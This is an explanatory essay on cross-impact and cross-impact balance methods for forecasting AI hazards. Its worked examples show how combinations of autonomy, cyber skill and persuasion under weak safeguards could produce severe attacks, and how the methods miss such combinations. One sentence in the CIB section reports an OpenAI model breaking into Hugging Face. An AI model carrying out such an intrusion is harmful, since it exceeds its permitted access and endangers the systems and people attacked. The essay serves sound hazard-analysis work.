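In Gordon's sample matrix, events 1 and 2 have initial probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40. The probability of event 2 given event 1 is 0.50, so both occur with probability 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The probability of event 1 given event 2 is 0.60, so both occur with probability 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. These two joint probabilities should be equal. All twelve conditional probabilities in the matrix are within their limits, yet each of the six pairs of events gives two different joint probabilities. For events 3 and 4, they are 0.45 and 0.275.

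Running the program does not reveal the contradiction. With only events 1 and 2 in the matrix, the final frequencies are exactly 0.25 and 0.40, because the program calculates the effect of non-occurrence from the same equation that gives the limits. But the two events occur together in 12.5% of the plays that begin with event 1 and 24% of those that begin with event 2. The average, 18.25%, follows from neither of the experts' answers. An analyst who checks only the frequencies of single events will miss this, and the frequencies of combinations, which matter most in a search for hazards, may be very inaccurate.

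If the entries are conditional probabilities, half of them are redundant. Once the experts have put the probability of event 2 given event 1 at 0.50, the probability of event 1 given event 2 has to be 0.125 / 0.40 = 0.31. Ten events would then need 45 conditional judgments rather than 90, though the analyst could still ask for the other 45 as a check.

### The reply that the entries are causes

Some developers of the method answered that an entry was meant to give the effect of one event on a later one, not a conditional probability. For instance, high autonomy might greatly help AI developers produce high cyber skill, while cyber skill that came first might do little for autonomy. The two entries would then not need to agree. Enzer and Alter concluded that conditional probabilities do not apply directly to causal situations, and Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, presented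 a causal model intended to avoid the criticisms of the correlational one.

Some evidence suggests that experts think this way. Schindler reports that Mitchell and Tydeman found that the standard question often confused respondents, and that they often took it to mean "if A has occurred first, what is the probability of B?"

The causal reading can reconcile the two figures in Gordon's matrix, but only if we know how often each event comes first. In Mitchell and Tydeman's approximation, the probability that both events occur is q × 0.125 + (1 − q) × 0.24, where q is the share of futures containing both events in which event 1 comes first. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.24. Choosing the order at random in effect assumes that q is one half, although nobody asked the experts to estimate q.

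Treating the estimates as causal effects also means losing the consistency checks. The limits used in those checks follow from a rule about ordinary conditional probabilities, so they do not apply to causal effects. The usual calculation of one event's probability when another fails to occur does not apply either, so the experts would have to estimate that probability separately. Without the checks, an analyst can no longer tell whether an asymmetry in the estimates reflects causation or a careless answer.

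Causal entries also leave out correlations between events that share a cause. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of a smoke alarm and a heat alarm. Neither sets off the other, but if one is ringing, the other probably is too. AI capabilities could be similarly related, since a larger training run may improve several at once. A purely causal matrix will underestimate how often such capabilities arrive together unless the analyst includes the training run as an event.

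### Attempts to repair the method

Enzer made the smallest repair. If the experts' answers implied that P(A given not B) was below 0 or above 1, a computer moved it to the nearest possible value and recalculated P(A given B). This assumes the experts were right about the direction of the effect and wrong only about its size. It doesn't resolve the contradiction in Gordon's matrix, because every entry there is already within its limits.

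Norman Dalkey (1972) used ordinary conditional probabilities and, as Roponen and Salo describe it, computed a possible set of scenario probabilities from a matrix without contradictions. But experts seldom produce such a matrix unaided. In this literature, a scenario specifies whether each event occurs. Dalkey also pointed out that judgments about pairs of events do not determine the probability of a whole scenario without more estimates or a further assumption.

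In Murray Turoff's method (1972), an interactive program showed experts what their answers implied, and they revised the answers until the results looked right. Turoff expressed the logarithm of each event's odds as a sum of contributions from the other events, plus a term for influences outside the list. To produce a scenario, the program took the event whose probability was closest to 0 or 1, assumed the likelier outcome, adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events, and repeated the process. Schindler objects that experts cannot be expected to hold a consistent model of a complex problem, and that nothing justifies treating the resulting scenario as the only one. For the three AI capabilities, Turoff's procedure produces the future in which none of them arrives, so an analyst looking for hazards would learn nothing from it.

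Duperrin and Godet (1974) accepted that experts' answers would conflict and looked for the best compromise. Their method, SMIC, gives every possible scenario an unknown probability. A program then finds probabilities that add up to 1 and fit the answers as closely as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences. For events 1 and 2 in Gordon's matrix, with the initial probabilities held fixed, SMIC would give a joint probability of 0.1825, halfway between the two conflicting figures. This is reasonable if both answers are noisy estimates of the same number, but not if one is a blunder or if the experts meant causal effects. Mitchell and Tydeman objected that many different sets of scenario probabilities can fit the answers equally well, so SMIC's ranking of scenarios is partly arbitrary.

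In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) concluded that such problems ruled out cross-impact analysis, in its form at the time, as a quantitative technique. They still recommended it for promoting discussion, and they thought some results could serve as a rough guide. They proposed replacing the simulated plays with bounds on the probability that several events occur together. Their criticism of the original algorithm holds up well, since even the sample matrix Gordon published eighteen years later was incoherent.

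Mitchell and Tydeman (1978) tried to keep the causal questions while following the rules of probability. For each pair of events, they distinguished eight outcomes according to which event was decided first and whether each one occurred. They asked for four conditional probabilities that specified the order, and for the probability that one event came first if both occurred. From the answers they calculated ordinary conditional probabilities, which they could check and adjust. Ten events form 45 pairs, so the method requires 225 judgments in addition to the initial probabilities. Some of the questions are hard to understand because an event that fails to occur has no obvious date of failure. Mitchell and Tydeman offered a shortcut that avoids those questions, but its error can reach 10–20% for strongly related events, which are often the ones a hazard forecast is about.

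Roponen and Salo ask experts how many times as likely one outcome becomes when another is known to happen. In the AI example, autonomy makes cyber skill 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 times as likely, and cyber skill makes autonomy 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 times as likely. This multiplier is always the same in both directions, so the experts give it only once and the contradiction in Gordon's matrix cannot arise. The experts can still contradict themselves in other ways. In a study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces, their answers implied that stable growth in the industry would raise the probability of at least one level of printing cost and lower none, which is impossible because the probabilities of the levels must add up to 1.

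Their program therefore fits a full set of scenario probabilities to the answers, matching the initial probabilities exactly and the multipliers as closely as possible. It adds one factor at a time and ignores pairs that the experts consider unrelated once other factors are known. The Finnish study had eleven factors with three outcomes each, which makes 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop calculated all their probabilities in 3.9 seconds. Unlike a simulation, the program always gives the same result for the same answers.

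But eleven such factors have at most 495 multipliers, far too few to determine 177,147 probabilities. Many solutions fit equally well, so the one Roponen and Salo report depends partly on where the software starts its search. They chose a starting point that gives results close to equal probabilities for all scenarios, which seems sensible without information to the contrary. Their method makes the probabilities coherent, but not necessarily correct.

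### Finding rare and severe combinations

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) note in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that many studies based on expert opinion develop between four and eight scenarios. They warn that this can understate the total risk, because the analyst may neglect the risk from the other scenarios.

The AI example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the harm is 100 units if all three capabilities arrive, 5 units if only autonomy and cyber skill do, and zero otherwise. The four most frequent outcomes cover 90% of the plays but only 23% of the expected harm. The other 77% comes from the fifth outcome, in which all three capabilities arrive.

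Adding more events makes the dangerous combination even harder to see. Seven more events would split the 4.2% of plays with all three capabilities among 128 scenarios, averaging about 0.03% each. None of these scenarios would look important in a ranking, even though the combination would be as likely as before.

Too few plays can also hide a rare outcome. Schindler reports that some early demonstrations used only twenty, and that one researcher found about fifty enough to give stable probabilities for single events. But in twenty plays, there is a 42% chance that the outcome with all three capabilities never appears. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 plays. Modern computers can easily fix this by running millions of plays, but an analyst who reads only the top of the list will still miss rare outcomes.

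A better way is to define the hazard first, for example as every scenario that contains all three capabilities, and then add up the probabilities of the scenarios that fit. The analyst can use the same total in the sensitivity tests to see which judgments change the risk, not just the frequency of single events.

The analyst should also ask how high the overall risk could be without contradicting the experts. Roponen and Salo show how to search for the set of probabilities that makes a chosen scenario as likely as possible while fitting the experts' judgments equally well. Salo and colleagues do the same for the overall risk, and let experts give ranges instead of exact figures. Their example is a nuclear waste repository, where regulators want estimates that do not understate the risk. The method needs an estimate of the harm in every scenario, which is a lot of work if experts have to supply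 each one.

For three capabilities, the range can be calculated by hand. Out of 100 futures, persuasion occurs in 10. Autonomy also occurs in 6 of those and cyber skill in 5, so all three occur together in at least 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 future and at most 5. The simulation's 4.2% is one value in this range of 1% to 5%. The panel has already judged every pair, so more pairwise judgments can't narrow the range, and a cautious analyst would report the upper bound of 5%.

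Analysts can also use the range to see which judgments deserve more work. If the probability of persuasion given cyber skill were 0.20 instead of 0.125, cyber skill would be present in 8 of the 10 futures with persuasion. That one change would quadruple the lowest possible risk, making the range 4% to 6%.

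## Cross-impact balances: finding combinations that hold together

Cross-impact balances (CIB) also model how one development affects another, but without probabilities. Experts score how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or inhibits each state of the others, and a computer searches for configurations in which every state has enough support from the rest. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for a German study of Europe's liberalised electricity markets and published it in 2006. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) recommends it for problems that are too complex to think through unaided and that depend on knowledge that is hard to quantify. Forecasting AI hazards is such a problem, since there is little data on how, for example, autonomy will affect safeguards.

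### Scores and the consistency rule

Scores usually run from −3 (strongly inhibits) through 0 (no influence) to +3 (strongly promotes). As in a cross-impact matrix, the score for A's influence on B can differ from the score for B's influence on A.

To test a configuration, the analyst takes the scores that its chosen states give and adds them up for every state of every descriptor. The total for a state is its impact sum. The configuration is consistent if no unchosen state has a higher sum than the chosen state of the same descriptor. In symbols, let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score that state k of descriptor i gives to state l of descriptor j. A configuration z is consistent if

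Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every descriptor j and every state l. A tie is enough to pass.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the rule with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, because Helen influences them both. The calculation reveals such indirect effects without experts having to judge them.

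### Eight configurations of autonomy, cyber skill and safeguards

A small AI example needs only three descriptors: the autonomy people grant to deployed agents, the agents' cyber skill, and the safeguards around them. Each number in the table scores the influence of the state on the left on the state at the top. The opposite of the state at the top (low or weak) gets the same number with the opposite sign.

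| | High autonomy | High cyber skill | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | – | +1 | +2 |
| Low autonomy | – | −1 | −1 |
| High cyber skill | +1 | – | +1 |
| Low cyber skill | −1 | – | −1 |
| Strong safeguards | −2 | 0 | – |
| Weak safeguards | +1 | 0 | – |

These invented scores are based on three assumptions: people give skilled agents more independence; developers tighten safeguards when agents become more autonomous; and strong safeguards, such as human approval of each action, then reduce autonomy.

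In the next table, a high or strong state passes if the sum shown is zero or more, and a low or weak state passes if it is zero or less. The last column gives each configuration's inconsistency, which is the largest gap in any descriptor between the best-supported state's sum and the chosen state's sum.

| Autonomy, cyber skill, safeguards | Sum for high autonomy | Sum for high cyber skill | Sum for strong safeguards | Descriptors that fail | Inconsistency |
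|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low, weak | 0 | −1 | −2 | None | 0 |
| Low, low, strong | −3 | −1 | −2 | Safeguards | 4 |
| Low, high, weak | +2 | −1 | 0 | Autonomy, cyber skill | 4 |
| Low, high, strong | −1 | −1 | 0 | Cyber skill | 2 |
| High, low, weak | 0 | +1 | +1 | Cyber skill, safeguards | 2 |
| High, low, strong | −3 | +1 | +1 | Autonomy, cyber skill | 6 |
| High, high, weak | +2 | +1 | +3 | Safeguards | 6 |
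| High, high, strong | −1 | +1 | +3 | Autonomy | 2 |

Only the first configuration is consistent, and it is barely so because high and low autonomy are tied. Low cyber skill counts one point against autonomy, and weak safeguards count one point for it.

The dangerous configuration is the seventh, in which autonomous agents with strong cyber skills operate under weak safeguards. CIB rejects it because, although autonomy and cyber skill support each other, their impacts sum to +3 for strong safeguards and −3 for weak ones. The rejection is sensible, since developers would probably not leave safeguards weak for long around such capable agents. But strengthening them would take time, and an attack could happen first, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

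The consistency rule selects futures that can last, so an analyst who reads only the list of consistent configurations will miss hazards that need only a short time to cause harm. The rule is better suited to dangers that persist because the rest of the configuration supports them, such as a market in which weak safeguards and rapid deployment reinforce each other.

### Tracing what happens before stability

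An analyst can find temporary configurations by following an inconsistent configuration as it changes, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession. A computer moves one or more of the failing descriptors to the state with the highest sum, recalculates all the sums, and repeats. The process ends in a consistent configuration or a repeating cycle.

In the example of the five acquaintances, one succession takes five steps to reach the consistent configuration with Nancy and Max on one side and the remaining three on the other. Along the way, all five briefly agree, which they don't do in either consistent configuration.

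Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for choosing what to change. All four lead to the same list of consistent configurations, but they can take different routes. The last column below shows the route each rule takes when the starting configuration is low autonomy, high cyber skill and weak safeguards, which could arise if a developer suddenly released a much more skilled model.

| Rule | What changes at each step | Route from low, high, weak |
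|---|---|---|
| Global | Every failing descriptor | High, low, weak → high, high, strong → low, high, strong → low, low, strong → low, low, weak |
| Incremental | Every failing descriptor, but only to a neighbouring state | The same, because each descriptor has only two states |
| Local | Only the descriptor with the largest gap | **High, high, weak** → high, high, strong → low, high, strong → low, low, strong → low, low, weak |
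| Adiabatic | Only the first failing descriptor on a list ordered from fastest to slowest | Through high, high, weak if autonomy changes faster than cyber skill; otherwise straight to low, low, weak |

Succession under the local rule passes through the dangerous configuration, but succession under the global rule, which Weimer-Jehle says analysts usually use, skips it. An analyst looking for temporary hazards should therefore not rely on the global rule alone. The adiabatic rule is attractive because it requires the analyst to specify which descriptors change fastest, and the danger depends largely on whether capabilities grow faster than safeguards.

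Several of these routes also include an implausible fall in cyber skill from high to low. Developers could withdraw a skilled model, but not one that anybody can download. If the analyst forbids cyber skill to fall, all four rules lead from low autonomy, high cyber skill and weak safeguards to the dangerous configuration. The succession then ends with low autonomy, high cyber skill and strong safeguards, which fails the original consistency test but cannot change under the new restriction.

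The order of changes can also be random. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) describes work by Vanessa Schweizer and colleagues that represents succession as a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current configuration and may involve chance. Suppose a computer picks one failing descriptor at random at each step and cyber skill can fall again. The chance of passing through the dangerous configuration is 50% when starting from either low, high, weak or high, low, weak. From the other five inconsistent starting points, the chance is zero unless the starting point is the dangerous configuration itself.

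Those percentages result from the random rule and are not real-world probabilities. Succession steps also have no dates, so the calculation cannot show whether safeguards stay weak for a week or for five years. The analyst has to estimate that duration separately to judge how much harm could occur.

### Relaxing the consistency rule

Analysts can also accept configurations that fail by a small margin, since scores are rough. Weimer-Jehle uses a threshold below which an inconsistency is not significant. In this example, relaxing the threshold is a poor way to include the hazard. Accepting inconsistencies up to 2 adds three configurations, and accepting them up to 4 adds two more. The dangerous configuration has an inconsistency of 6, so the analyst would have to accept all eight configurations to include it. Its inconsistency is high because developers have strong reasons to respond to it.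 In general, the more alarming a combination is, the more likely a relaxed threshold is to leave it out.

Another approach is to find how large a disturbance would be needed to leave a consistent configuration. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, let each descriptor switch to any state whose sum is within a chosen distance of the current state's. In their example about trade, security and economic growth, four of 36 configurations are consistent. When they allow disturbances of up to 3 points, the four merge into two groups, because configurations within each group can turn into one another.

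Applied to the AI example, this test finds the danger much sooner. In the stable configuration of low autonomy, low cyber skill and weak safeguards, high autonomy scores the same as low autonomy, high cyber skill scores 2 points below low, and strong safeguards score 4 points below weak. A disturbance of 2 points is enough to raise both autonomy and cyber skill while safeguards stay weak. However, the program Kemp-Benedict and his co-authors describe then applies global succession and records only the stable configuration at the end. Here succession would lead back to the starting configuration, so the program would report no change. To find temporary hazards, an analyst would have to save the configurations the disturbances produce.

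### What a score means without probabilities

A score of +2 has meaning only in comparison with other influences on the same descriptor, and it does not measure how likely a state is. Weimer-Jehle proves that the consistent configurations stay the same if an analyst multiplies every score that a descriptor receives by the same positive number, or adds the same number to all the scores that one state gives to another descriptor's states. The method therefore gives no probability for a consistent configuration, so an analyst cannot multiply probability by harm as in the cross-impact example with three capabilities.

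Weimer-Jehle describes the scale as ordinal, meaning that it only ranks influences by strength. But adding the scores treats one influence of +2 as exactly equal to two influences of +1, even if the expert meant only that the first was stronger than either of the others. Adding the scores also means that an effect that requires two states together needs an extra descriptor.

Local succession also assumes that scores are comparable across descriptors, because it compares their gaps. Tripling every score for cyber skill would not change the list of consistent configurations. But in the configuration low, high, weak, cyber skill would then have a larger gap than autonomy and would change first. The route would lead directly to the stable configuration and miss the dangerous one. An analyst who uses the local rule therefore needs to ask experts for scores that are comparable between descriptors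 as well as within them.

Users also disagree about what the scores measure. Weimer-Jehle uses them for the strength of an influence, while *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) uses them for confidence that an influence exists. These can differ widely, since an expert may be certain of a weak effect or doubtful about a very strong one. Homer-Dixon's team also gives a zero when it finds no influence, is highly uncertain, or finds that opposing influences cancel out. For a hazard search, it would be better to mark uncertain entries and rerun the calculation with positive and negative values for them, because an unknown effect could be what makes a combination dangerous.

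### How much can depend on one score

The AI example contains twelve independent scores, each with a mirror image for the opposite state. Raising or lowering one score at a time by one point gives 24 possible changes, six of which alter the list of consistent configurations. The first three rows below show one-point changes, and the last shows a three-point change.

| Judgment | Original score | New score | Consistent configurations |
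|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards promote high autonomy | +1 | +2 | None |
| Strong safeguards inhibit high autonomy | −2 | −1 | Low, low, weak; high, high, strong |
| Low autonomy inhibits high cyber skill | −1 | 0 | Low, low, weak; low, high, strong |
| High autonomy promotes strong safeguards | +2 | −1 | Low, low, weak; high, high, weak |

The first change breaks the tie that made the original configuration consistent. Succession then cycles without settling. Autonomy and cyber skill rise, developers strengthen the safeguards, the safeguards reduce autonomy, cyber skill falls, and developers relax the safeguards again. If cyber skill rises before developers strengthen the safeguards, every cycle includes the dangerous configuration. An analyst who looked only for consistent configurations would find none.

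None of the 24 one-point changes makes the dangerous configuration consistent. Making it consistent takes a three-point change, as in the last row, where experts believe that high autonomy weakens safeguards, perhaps because people cannot keep up with what the agents do. The rejection of the dangerous configuration is therefore fairly robust, while the acceptance of the supposedly stable one is fragile. But experts could reasonably disagree about whether autonomy strengthens or weakens safeguards. If they do, the analyst should report both results instead of averaging the scores. Averaging +2 and −1 gives +0.5, which would reject the dangerous configuration and hide the disagreement.

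### Linking matrices to handle more descriptors

A realistic forecast might need descriptors for several capabilities, safeguards, regulation, competition and attackers. With 20 descriptors of three states each, there are about 3.5 billion configurations and 3,420 scores. Linked and multi-level versions of CIB divide the descriptors among smaller matrices. Splitting the 20 descriptors into matrices of 11 and 10, with one descriptor in both, would leave about 236,000 configurations in total and 1,800 scores.

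Under Zhao's formal rule for joining the results, the analyst finds the consistent configurations of each matrix separately, then combines those that agree on every shared descriptor. The rule requires that descriptors that do not appear in the same matrix have no direct influence on each other. This condition is risky in a hazard search. If one matrix covers AI capabilities and the other covers attackers, the analyst has to assume that capabilities affect attackers only through the shared descriptors.

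Joining matrices can also lose configurations. Suppose both matrices include safeguards. Strong safeguards get a sum of +3 from capabilities in the first matrix and −1 from commercial competition in the second. In a single large matrix, their sum would be +2 and they would be consistent. But they are inconsistent in the second matrix alone, so no joined configuration can contain them. An analyst should therefore check the joined results against the full set of scores, at least for configurations that look dangerous.

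Kemp-Benedict and colleagues instead reduce the wider environment to one descriptor whose states are whole scenarios. In their test with global, regional and national descriptors, the full matrix had 20 consistent configurations and the reduced one had 15. Succession led to most of the missing configurations from only a few starting points, but a rare hazard could be among them. The shortcut is valid only if the smaller system cannot push the larger one into a different scenario. They consider this assumption reasonable for Jamaica and the world economy but questionable for Denmark, because it belongs to the European Union. The assumption would also be doubtful for a leading AI developer, since one release can change what competitors, regulators and attackers do.

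Influences may also change over time. In dynamic CIB, the analyst builds a new matrix for the next period after seeing the results of the last. Zhao proposes building the matrices for all periods at the start and linking the consistent configuration with the largest weight in each. A configuration's weight is the number of starting points from which succession leads to it. Zhao's method avoids repeated meetings with experts, but as Zhao notes, the chain could jump from an extremely good future to an extremely bad one. The method also drops every consistent configuration with a smaller weight.

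Recent work at Weimer-Jehle's research centre in Stuttgart deals with some of the same difficulties. According to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, one current project combines CIB with an energy model to build scenarios in several stages, allowing for disruptions and changes of path. Another, running from 2025 to 2030, tests combinations of land-use policies under different future conditions. A similar design for AI would keep safeguards out of the main matrix and test each set of them against every consistent combination of capabilities and uses, so it would not assume that safeguards adjust whenever they are needed.

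### The Cascade Institute's model of global crises

The largest recent application comes from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies how crises in different global systems affect one another. The April 2026 version of its Polycrisis Core Model has 11 descriptors, such as the economy, energy, health, violence and information technology, with 45 states in total. The team made 1,832 judgments about how these states would affect one another in 2040. Of the 4,050,000 possible configurations, 11 are consistent.

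Homer-Dixon highlights three of them. "Illiberal blocs" combines illiberal democracies, rival blocs, low growth and continued reliance on fossil fuels. "Mad Max" combines collapsed states, widespread violence and economic failure. The "Hope Attractor" combines strong democracies, low violence and breakthroughs in clean energy and food production. Succession leads to "Illiberal blocs" from about 41% of all configurations, to "Mad Max" from 17%, and to the "Hope Attractor" from 1.3%.

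The model shows that CIB can find self-sustaining catastrophes as well as desirable futures. Mad Max has the highest total impact score of the three, which Homer-Dixon interprets as resistance to disturbance. But the percentages are not probabilities, because every starting point counts equally, however far-fetched. They also depend on how finely the team divided each descriptor and on the succession rule, which Homer-Dixon calls "critically important". His team changes one descriptor at a time and allows only certain moves, so global warming, for example, cannot jump from below 2.5°C to above 4°C.

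Homer-Dixon concludes that the Hope Attractor "is real". A later presentation, *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), says the model identifies the world's "most plausible states in coming decades". The calculation supports a narrower claim, that the team's judgments imply such a future could sustain itself. Weimer-Jehle lists this as one of the limits of CIB: it studies mental models of reality, not reality itself. Homer-Dixon plans to publish the matrix and the reasons for the scores so others can test how far the results depend on them.

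The team is now looking for routes from the present to the Hope Attractor. Among the roughly 50,000 configurations that lead there, it has found one that is only four steps from today's world. Analysts could use the same search to find dangers, by looking for starting points close to the present from which succession passes through a hazardous configuration. In the AI example, the stable configuration is one step away from two such starting points, because raising either autonomy or cyber skill alone makes the dangerous combination a possible next step.

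## What judgments about pairs cannot show

In his 1994 guide to the cross-impact method, Gordon admits that some of the most important interactions may involve three or more events at once. He left these interactions out because the work of collecting judgments "would grow tremendously".

The first section's example shows why this omission matters. A severe attack has a 1% chance within a year if AI systems have at most two of autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion, and a 20% chance if they have all three. In a second, hypothetical world, the chance is always 1%. A perfectly informed expert would answer every question about one or two of the capabilities identically for both worlds, so any calculation that uses only those answers would give the same result for both.

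### The example in a cross-impact matrix

Suppose an analyst adds the attack to a cross-impact matrix as a fourth event and asks how likely it would be if each capability arrived alone. The answer is 1% each time, so all three odds ratios are 1. The program starts with odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies them by 1 three times, so it still gives a 1% risk when all three capabilities are present, although the true risk is 20%.

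Gordon suggests that a gap between an event's initial and final probabilities can result from inconsistent judgments or from missing higher-order combinations. In this example, the attack's probability starts and ends at 1%, so there is no gap.

The panel could instead give ordinary conditional probabilities, which allow for the chance that the other capabilities arrive too and so partly reflect the three-way effect. In the earlier run with three AI capabilities, all three occurred together in 4.2% of plays. The attack would then have an overall probability of 1.8%, rising to 2.6% given autonomy, 3.0% given cyber skill and 9.0% given persuasion. If the program decides last whether the attack occurs, these figures produce a risk of 19.5% with all three capabilities, which is nearly right. But they also produce about 7% for autonomy and persuasion without cyber skill, and 8% for cyber skill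 and persuasion without autonomy, when the true figure for both is 1%.

The combined effect of three capabilities barely shows in judgments about pairs when each capability is rare. If each had an independent 10% chance of arriving, the chance of all three arriving would be 0.1%. The correct probability of an attack would be 1.02% overall and 1.19% given any one capability, a difference too small for any panel to judge reliably. Even if experts gave these exact probabilities, the matrix would put the probability of an attack given all three capabilities at only 1.6%. And experts could work out the correct probabilities only if they already knew what the three capabilities do together.

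### What consistency ratings can express

In consistency analysis, the attack becomes a descriptor whose states are "attack" and "no attack". Suppose for simplicity that an attack is certain when all three capabilities are present and impossible otherwise. Each capability is either present or absent, so there are 16 configurations. The panel rules out three pairs: an attack without autonomy, an attack without cyber skill, and an attack without persuasion. This removes seven configurations and leaves only one with an attack, in which all three capabilities are present. The ratings therefore correctly show that the attack requires each capability.

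Judgments about pairs cannot record that autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion together produce an attack. The configuration with all three capabilities and no attack is impossible, but it stays on the list because the panel cannot justifiably rule out any pair in it. Each capability often occurs without an attack, since an attack requires all three, and any two of the capabilities can occur together.

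This mistake does little damage in a search for hazards, because it leaves too many configurations on the list. A panel that reads whole configurations will still come across the one with all three capabilities. But the cross-impact matrix assigns the same combination a probability of only 1%, so the analyst has no reason to look at it again.

### A balance that only three capabilities can tip

CIB can express the full rule if the hazard has its own descriptor. For example, each capability present could add 1 point to "attack", and each one missing could add 3 points to "no attack".

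| Capabilities present | Points for "attack" | Points for "no attack" | Better-supported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | No attack |
| One | 1 | 6 | No attack |
| Two | 2 | 3 | No attack |
| All three | 3 | 0 | Attack |

This works because CIB compares totals, so one missing capability can outweigh two that are present. The same scores would fail with four capabilities, because three present capabilities would tie with one missing capability at 3 points each, and CIB accepts ties. The analyst would need a finer scale, perhaps with half a point for each capability present.

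CIB cannot express every joint effect in this way. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Suppose each driver's choice adds or subtracts points for a collision. Adding up the points for the two collision cases counts each driver's "left" score once and "right" score once, and so does adding up the points for the two safe cases. The two totals are therefore equal, so the points cannot be above zero in both collision cases and below zero in both safe cases. A hazard that arises from a mismatch, for example between two AI agents that follow different conventions, would need an extra descriptor for the mismatch.

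For the three capabilities, the scores give the right answer only because the analyst already knew it. Somebody had to think of the attack to make it a descriptor, and choosing the scores required knowing that the attack needs all three capabilities. Filling in the matrix does not uncover the hazard, but recording it is still useful because the computer can then work out which combinations of regulation, competition and access would keep all three capabilities in place.

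### The number of questions about triples

The obvious remedy is to ask the panel about more than two events at a time. The table shows how many questions the panel would have to answer if it judged every event given every possible set of one, two or three others.

| Events in the study | Given one other | Given two others | Given three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 360 | 840 |
| 20 | 380 | 3,420 | 19,380 |
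| 40 | 1,560 | 29,640 | 365,560 |

Gordon thought 1,560 judgments were already so many that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Answering the 29,640 questions for forty events would take about twelve 40-hour weeks at one minute each.

The panel would also miss the hazard in the example if it judged each event given two others, because the attack's probability stays at 1% with any two capabilities. The attack is itself an event, so a hazard that needs three capabilities involves four events. To find it, the panel would have to judge each event given three others, as in the last column.

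But most of these questions are irrelevant to the attack. If the panel asks only how ten capabilities affect one specified harm, it needs 10 questions about single capabilities, 45 about pairs and 120 about triples. At a minute each, these would take about three hours, and each further harm would take another three.

Starting with all ten capabilities present can be quicker still. The panel answers 11 questions, judging the risk once with all ten and then again with each capability removed in turn. If the risk falls from 20% to 1% when any one of autonomy, cyber skill or persuasion is missing, and otherwise stays the same, the panel has found the three-way hazard. The method fails when two separate sets of capabilities can each lead to the same harm, because removing a capability from one set leaves the other intact. Experts may also find it much harder to imagine a system with nine specified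 abilities than one with two.

### Merging, selecting and assuming

An analyst can avoid separate questions about triples by merging several capabilities into one descriptor. In the earlier grid with five descriptors, the three capabilities have three levels each, so the merged descriptor would have 27 states. Merging would raise the number of pair ratings from 67 to 112, and the panel would also have to judge whether each of the 27 states is possible. The panel could then relate any combination of the three capabilities directly to an attack. But ten capabilities that are each present or absent would make 1,024 merged states, so the analyst has to choose which to merge. Gordon's practice of combining closely related events, by contrast, treats two events as one, which saves work but can lose the case in which only one of them happens.

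Asking only about suspicious triples takes the least work, but it finds only what somebody already suspects, as does a list of descriptors drawn from known harms. The panel could add some triples chosen at random. Ten capabilities give 120 triples, so a random 20 would have a one-in-six chance of including any particular one.

A third approach is to calculate a probability for every configuration, as Roponen and Salo do. Such a distribution can represent a three-way effect, but pair judgments do not determine the distribution, so the analyst has to add an assumption. Maximum entropy, a common choice, selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits the answers. For answers about pairs, this assumes no further interaction among three events. That may be sensible in other kinds of forecast, but a hazard search is meant to find such interactions. Reporting the whole range of probabilities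 that fit the answers would be more honest. In the example, correct answers for each capability alone and for each pair are compatible with any risk from 0 to 100% when all three capabilities are present.

How much this matters depends on how often three-way effects occur. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI capabilities, but researchers have studied it in software and antibiotics.

### How many conditions it takes to make software fail

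In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven failed only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, that failure would require two conditions. The researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing, and compared the results with those of earlier studies of other software.

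In one of those studies, 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices gave enough detail to count the conditions that caused the failure. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) attribute about 40% of the web server's failures to a single condition and about 30% to two. A tester who considered only pairs could therefore expect to miss about 3% of the failures in the medical devices and up to 30% of those in the web server.

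The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, so testing every combination of four to six factors gives strong assurance, but testing every pair is not enough. NIST's earlier page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the evidence from six studies as "certainly not conclusive".

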